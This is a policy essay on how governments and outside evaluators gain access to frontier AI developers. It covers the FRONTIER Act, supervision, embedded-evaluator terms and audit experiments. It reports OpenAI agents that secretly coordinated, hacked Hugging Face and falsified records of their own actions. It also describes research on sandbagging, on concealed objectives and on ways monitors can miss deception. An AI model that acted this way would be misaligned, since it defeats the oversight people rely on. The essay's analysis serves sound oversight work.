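The Commission had written detailed rules on access but was still waiting to see one model, while the US government had taken two models off the market with hardly any formal right to information about models. The comparison is not quite fair to the Commission, which could not yet use its powers, but it shows that access and control depend little on each other. The US government's power to withdraw models may also have given it more access, because a company that has seen a rival's product withdrawn will probably cooperate with a "voluntary" test.

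Export controls are poorly suited to making AI safe. They govern who may receive a technology, so they have little bearing on what an American company does with a model among its American staff. Officials cannot easily use them to require a better test environment or a second opinion on a risk assessment. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the government is using its access well. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

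### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

A bill in Congress would replace much of this ad hoc system with law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July after working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, much as SB 53 does, but they would have to report theft of weights or loss of control even if nobody was injured. They would have 72 hours to report and could be fined up to $1 million a day. Cruise's first crash report stayed incomplete for 31 days, and a company that hid an incident for that long could owe $31 million.

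The largest developers, those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit the company placed on its work. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the wording first. Officials could see the unredacted report and the material behind it on request.

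Access is less clear for the middle tier, which begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. Those companies would need a yearly compliance audit. One clause gives officials only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while another requires companies to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would need to decide which clause applies.

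The companies would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The bill offers some protection against this conflict of interest. The department could demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored the warning. But the bill would make verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes a reason to be careful.

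Such a re-check would be less conclusive than Gujarat's because verifiers must judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A bad report probably would not force a change either. After each assessment, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The listed penalties cover failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or not replying, but not rejecting a recommendation. However, later regulations could make some corrections mandatory, and a company must still obey its own published framework.

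The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 unless renewed. Companies could challenge either in court, and disobeying one would carry fines of up to $10 million a day (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*). Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process. Companies would get written reasons and a hearing, but officials might have no remedy for a serious risk that is not yet imminent.

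The bill defines a frontier model as SB 53 does, by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the rules, and covering them would take a new Act of Congress.

In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In its original form it would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it overrides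 only weaker state laws and covers more incidents. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Why internal use is hard to see

Internal deployment means a company's use of a model inside its own business, whether or not the public can use it. A developer may use a new model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor while customers still have the previous one. If the model is dangerous because it can break into computers or deceive the people who monitor it, the danger begins when the company starts using it internally.

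Most disclosure duties begin only when a developer deploys a model or places it on the market. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both treat deployment as making a model available to a third party, so neither requires a public report on a model that the developer keeps in-house. The EU's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can include building a model into the company's own system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

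That appears to bring a frontier developer's internal use within the Act, but use outside the European Union may not count, because the Act defines putting a system into service by its use in the Union. A company that runs its newest model only in its California offices can therefore argue that its European duties have not started.

The quarterly summaries under SB 53 are meant to fill this gap, and they are better than nothing. But the company decides how to carry out the assessment and which parts to include in the summary. The summaries may also arrive too late. A company could begin using a model in January and replace it in March, and the state might first read about it in April.

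Sometimes the company itself does not know what its systems are doing. OpenAI disclosed in August that its AI agents had coordinated on message boards for months without anyone detecting it before they hacked Hugging Face. A summary written during those months could have been honest and still left this out. The computers probably kept some trace of what the agents did, but, as at Railtrack, nobody had put the information together. An official with a right to search the logs might have found it, but only by knowing roughly what to look for or by having software that could detect it.

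Outsiders cannot fill the gaps in what governments may see. People on the street saw a Cruise car hit a woman, and other traders noticed JPMorgan's position because it moved prices. But if a model misbehaves on a developer's internal network, nobody outside sees it until it reaches somebody else's computer. Employees are the main alternative source. The AI Office now runs an inbox where staff and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security, but it depends on an employee recognising a problem and deciding to risk reporting it.

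The FRONTIER Act would go further than any law now in force in the United States. Its verifiers would have to assess internal use as well as released models, and its emergency orders could stop internal use. Trahan's revision would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The Carnegie report also lists this as something California has yet to address. A company improving its models this way could change them much faster than a report every six months can describe.

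### Supervisors on the banking model

Reports and yearly audits are therefore poorly suited to overseeing internal deployment, and some AI regulation researchers prefer supervision like that used in banking. The law article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues in general terms that the leading companies warrant it. A government agency might station a small team at each developer, with a standing right to read logs, try unreleased models and question staff. The team could ask about a new kind of internal use the week it began, without waiting for legislation to cover it. The main differences from the FRONTIER Act's verifiers are that supervisors would work for the state and their agency could issue orders.

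Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The OCC had about 65 people at JPMorgan in 2012. Teams of that size at five AI developers would total 325 people. At $500,000 per person a year, including computing power and secure offices, they would cost about $163 million, or $33 million per company. A company that only just falls into the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so supervision would add roughly 1 per cent. The companies could pay through fees, as national banks do for the OCC. But an agency funded by fees from five companies would not want to lose one of them. Smaller developers would also need lighter treatment.

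Staffing is a harder problem. Those 325 people would be more than twice the AI Office's entire staff, and most would need skills that developers pay very high salaries for. A team of ten who understand the models would probably achieve more than 65 who do not, and ten may be all a government can recruit. They could still do useful work with good tools for searching logs and the right to call in outside experts, which the EU's rules already allow.

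The shortage of experts also makes capture more likely, because people with these skills will move between the agency and the companies. The field is small enough that one contributor to the Carnegie report now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's reports, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and governments need people who know the industry. But an examiner who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to write a harsh finding about it. Rotating examiners and making them wait before joining a company they supervised would help, though both make recruitment harder, and rotation can lose knowledge, as it did at JPMorgan.

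Governments can also be captured by the firms they regulate. An unnamed EU official told reporters in October that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Hiring more supervisors in Brussels would not remove that hesitation.

Access to a model's weights also creates a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service might bribe or hack anyone who can copy them. Supervisors can reduce this risk by working only on the company's premises and never taking the weights away. The FRONTIER Act lets companies ban compliance auditors under the Act from copying documents, or even restrict their notes. But such limits also make it harder for the agency to check its own staff's work or compare what two companies have told it.

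Secrecy also protects the supervisors. The FRONTIER Act would exempt its verifiers' reports to the government from the Freedom of Information Act, though companies would have to publish redacted versions. If supervisors were slow to act on a serious weakness, the public might never find out unless something went wrong, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. A law could require the agency to publish its findings after a fixed delay, once the weakness was repaired or the model retired.

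Copying bank supervision unchanged would be a mistake, given the delays at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank. An AI supervisor would need at least a fixed deadline for deciding how to respond to a serious finding, and a named official who has to make that decision.

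## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. No government had a supervisor inside OpenAI who could ask for the records. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI's own account and from three researchers whom the company let into its offices for six days.

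Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), contains their findings and a dated log of what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI published its own post-mortem on the same day, 26 August. The post-mortem drew partly on the researchers' work, but they did not see its text beforehand or check its claims.

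No law required OpenAI to admit the outside researchers, who could investigate only because the company invited them. California's SB 53 gives no one the right to send in investigators, and it probably did not even require OpenAI to report the break-in. The EU's AI Office had not yet sent its first formal requests for information when the researchers finished their work.

### Terms set in advance

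On 29 July, the day the work began, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six were similar to questions that METR had already published as an outline for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was the most likely to shift some of the blame. The researchers concluded that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible.

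OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for a study of the break-in, but OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

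In its outline, METR had also asked whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement covered none of these questions. The two sides also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. A public investigator would probably have started with those subjects. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's training and the FAA's oversight as well as the missing bolts, and it did not need Boeing's agreement.

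The researchers took no payment, which is METR's policy for independent assessments, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in the analysis. This was very different from the fee that a Gujarat factory paid its auditor, because the credits went into the investigation itself. Still, the researchers depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them print 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the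 main model was trained and used. OpenAI commented on the draft too, and the researchers made some changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected itself, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a partial reconstruction of the message board the agents had used. The researchers asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and the board's full 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, on 1 August, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

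OpenAI invited the outside investigators back. On 3 August they sent the company a list of data that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They added that they could go ahead without the data if they described the gap clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that a complete reconstruction would take substantially longer.

On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers began matching messages on the board to the agents that had written them. The matches suggested that their roughly 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and they said so in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at about 30 per cent, and offered a fuller set of transcripts.

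For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a search simple enough for the researchers to understand and assess, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board during the incident. With the earlier transcripts, this gave them about 1,300 transcripts. To check the set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent behind each one. Agents in the set had posted well over 95 per cent of the messages, although many transcripts lacked short stretches. The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. The OCC, by contrast, had an audit report that contradicted what a JPMorgan executive told it, but never compared the two.

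The researchers learned only on their third visit, from the extra data, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. If they had reported after the first visit, they would have treated those records as true. The cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI may have started with a small selection because its own investigation was still going on, but it gave more each time the researchers identified a gap. The researchers' right to describe the limits of their evidence probably helped, because until OpenAI supplied the missing transcripts, they could not have reported honestly without saying that most of the activity was missing.

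### What stayed out of reach

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that the outside investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. Although this was a reasonable precaution, it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do if, for example, the tasks had been possible.

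The outside researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for each dataset, much as JPMorgan's examiners had to ask for trading positions while working inside the bank's building. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the outside researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

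Even with the fuller data, the researchers could read very little of it. They had six days for some 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes). Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take twelve and a half days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and their errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

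GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. The researchers found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using a rival company's model would have reduced that risk, but it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An official with a full right to search the logs would face the same difficulty, because access to logs on this scale is of little use without software that can be trusted to read them.

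### The next invitation

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also cited the increase in their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the time OpenAI's staff made for them during an unusually busy period.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and its researchers did not want to discourage those companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that they were conscious of this throughout and that it affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their substantive claims.

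The footnote makes them more credible, but readers can't tell from it which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. An unpaid auditor can still have something to lose, in this case the next invitation. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. It called for a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with power to require independent verification of safety claims and to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

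ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can ask a court to order the release of documents, which an invited evaluator cannot do, but it can ask only after something has gone wrong.

### Promises in September, negotiations in October

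Within three weeks of the report, the companies promised outsiders much more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside an AI company with access to non-public material. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that includes independent evaluation but no rules for carrying it out.

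In an open letter the same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Protection from retaliation would address the worry in the METR and Redwood footnote if it covers cases where a company quietly stops inviting a critic.

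The companies were less generous in private talks than in their public promises. Reuters reported in October, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. They also worried that an evaluator's staff might carry secrets to a rival. Ideas for preventing this included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can apply at most to individual staff. That is fortunate, because an organisation that sees several companies can notice when one is doing something unusual.

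Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of whole reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

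The dispute is hard to settle because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose a company measures how much its own AI models speed up its research. Outsiders need that figure to judge how soon the models might improve themselves with little human involvement, but a rival could use it to decide which methods to copy. For now, the company usually decides what to redact, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the public learns about the risk. It also chooses the evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

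### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on 15 October. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. The company cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

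METR has the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level of access. Its current task is to check the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

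A company has some reason to find out whether it can trust a reviewer before showing them everything. But under this system, the evaluators with the least freedom to publish also have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, since Anthropic decides who gets promoted. A fixed rule would be better, such as promotion after two reviews without a leak.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it seems less likely than METR to fall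 out with a leading AI developer. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way of funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### A report with most of its evidence removed

On 5 November, METR published its next major assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, but it is the best example so far of how redaction works when a company cooperates. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

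METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and the assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

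Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they did not know about Tesla's crash narratives. But they cannot test METR's reasoning. This matters more than usual because another expert might have read the redacted evidence differently. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewed that section of the company's public August report, having also seen a private version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a judgment that a company with a veto might well have cut.

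Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a stronger argument than Tesla's claim that a paragraph about a crash would help its competitors, because here publication could make AI development more dangerous. But it has much less force against telling a government office that can keep the information secret than against telling the public.

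### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Each organisation has a different subject and different terms.

Apollo's arrangement is the most fully described. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo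 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than what METR had proposed in October, which was that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

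Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy. It will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company OpenAI considered buying is an odd choice for an independent assessor.

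Critics focused on how freely assessors can talk to staff. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

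The restriction on conversations seems to me the worst of the terms. The engineers with concerns may be the ones left off the list, and few will speak up if their employer must hear about it first. At Boeing, the engineer who asked about the single sensor had no easy route to the FAA either. In its October proposal, METR had asked for private interviews with staff, which would have avoided the problem.

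Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomed the credible partners and valuable work, which nobody had forced OpenAI to accept, but thought the arrangement plainly fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both are right about the terms. Still, four months is much longer than six days, and Apollo's permission to report a refused attestation makes it harder for OpenAI to hide something by staying silent.

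### A request from Parliament

Governments have no automatic right to read what the evaluators leave out. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that had called for a new regulator, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company refused a week later. White (2026), writing on its behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called the decision a trade-off the company was still assessing.

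Byrne replied the same day, 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted the case for keeping the material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. American road safety officials already read the full account of a robotaxi crash even when the public sees a redacted one, but they have a standing order to enforce, whereas Byrne had to request the material.

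## Experiments on how much access an AI auditor needs

METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published report on Anthropic, and the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model behind most of the attack. It is hard to tell from such cases how much the missing access mattered, because nobody knows what the auditors would have found with it. Researchers can partly answer this by hiding a known fault in a model, giving auditors different amounts of access and comparing which auditors find it.

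### From answers to training records

An auditor with black-box access can only query a model and read its answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave to each word it wrote. White-box access gives full access to the model. The auditor can train it further and inspect its weights and activations, which are the numbers each layer computes and passes on while the model works out an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can have this without the other kinds, as the investigators at OpenAI largely did.

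Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong knows only that those queries did not reveal a fault. A developer who knows the queries can also correct the answers without fixing the fault. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail, or train it briefly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it does not normally show.

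Auditors can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose they worry that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no detector can predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Sample conversations without pandering would be weaker evidence.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. They reason that a system's answers to queries show how it will behave in practice, whatever is going on inside it, and that queries carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor could accept both papers, since the minimum may not be enough, but neither measured how much the same audit improves with more access.

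### Trading access for data

Cen returned to the question in November 2026 with two colleagues, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They point out that auditors can also run short of data, meaning the number of queries they can make, and of computing power. A company that refuses to open its model might offer more queries instead, and both sides would need to know how well those queries make up for the missing access.

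The auditor in these experiments is a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained to evaluate another model. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answers. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind each answer. Further levels add the model's layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the answer. At every level, the researchers varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents computing power, and ran each combination 64 times.

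One task was to estimate unfairness, measured as a gap between groups. If a bank's model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and used the probe to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, while adding access to the model's layers cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and a black-box auditor already sees those answers.

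Another task was to detect a company that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 more small classifiers and scored the probe by how well it separated swapped responses from honest ones. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

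A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the answer then added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With access to all of these, the probe scored roughly 0.69, averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power tested. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved results little.

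These figures assume that the cheater takes care to pick a substitute on which the model is about as confident as it was on the real query. Without that precaution, the raw score alone was enough for nearly perfect detection. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the other side cheats.

It also means that two "black-box" audits may differ a good deal. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, cannot see the weights of the medical models it examines in the main test. But each query returns the medical model's log-odds, a measure of its confidence, which Goyal and colleagues would count as one level deeper than a bare answer.

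### Catching a language model in a lie

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A user asks the model whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe is given the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and must classify whether the reply is a lie. The table gives the largest probe's average scores across the four models.

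| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The layer nearest the answer as well | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Five more layers as well | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of looking inside the model came from one layer. Audits with access to that layer did better with 100 transcripts than audits without it did with 3,000. Computing power mattered little, since a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

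The researchers then looked for combinations of access and transcript count that gave the same quality and joined them into a curve, which is clearest for the Mistral model. The probe scored 0.883 with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, 0.884 with one internal layer and 180 transcripts, and 0.885 with four layers and 100 transcripts. Opening one layer therefore reduced the number of transcripts needed by 2,820, while opening three more reduced it by only another 80. A company that wanted to keep every layer closed could compensate by supplying about 17 times as many transcripts, but only if it also provided word probabilities. Without them, the probe reached only 0.798 with all 3,000 transcripts.

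On Qwen, extra transcripts did not make up for having less access. A probe using word probabilities from 3,000 transcripts scored 0.884, almost the same as on Mistral, but a probe using one internal layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.983. A regulator that used the Mistral results to decide how many extra transcripts could replace internal access, and then applied that number to Qwen, would accept a much worse audit than it could have had.

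### What small test models leave out

The classifiers in the unfairness and cheating tasks took five numbers as input and, judging by their layer sizes, had 865 parameters each. The largest probe in the unfairness task had 200,000, more than 200 times as many as the model under audit. No auditor will have that advantage over a frontier model. In the unfairness task, deeper access helped mainly when the probe was small and had plenty of queries, so it might be more useful to an auditor whose computing power is modest compared with the developer's.

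The lie detectors had a different advantage, which was that they learned from labelled examples. The researchers could label a reply as a lie because they had the model's instructions and knew that it otherwise answered correctly. An auditor who suspects a new kind of deception has no such examples. When Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

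One of these new kinds of lies resembles a behavior that worries safety evaluators. A user who states a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model picks a wrong answer although it gives a different one in neutral conditions. The detectors with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Those with only the text and word probabilities did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56. More training data also tended to make the detectors with deeper access worse at spotting new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on.

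The experiments also test only access to the model itself. They don't measure how much an auditor would learn from training data or internal documents, which Goyal and colleagues suggest adding later, or from talking to staff. The FAA might have learned more from an hour with the Boeing engineer who had asked about the single sensor than from many extra test flights.

### Games with a planted secret

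Other researchers have tested whole audits as games. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, a group largely from Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its behaviour. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three identified it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, and the team that could only query the model failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and the game does not show whether the weights or the training data explain the successes.

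In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the game thousands of times. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to it. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses in each audit.

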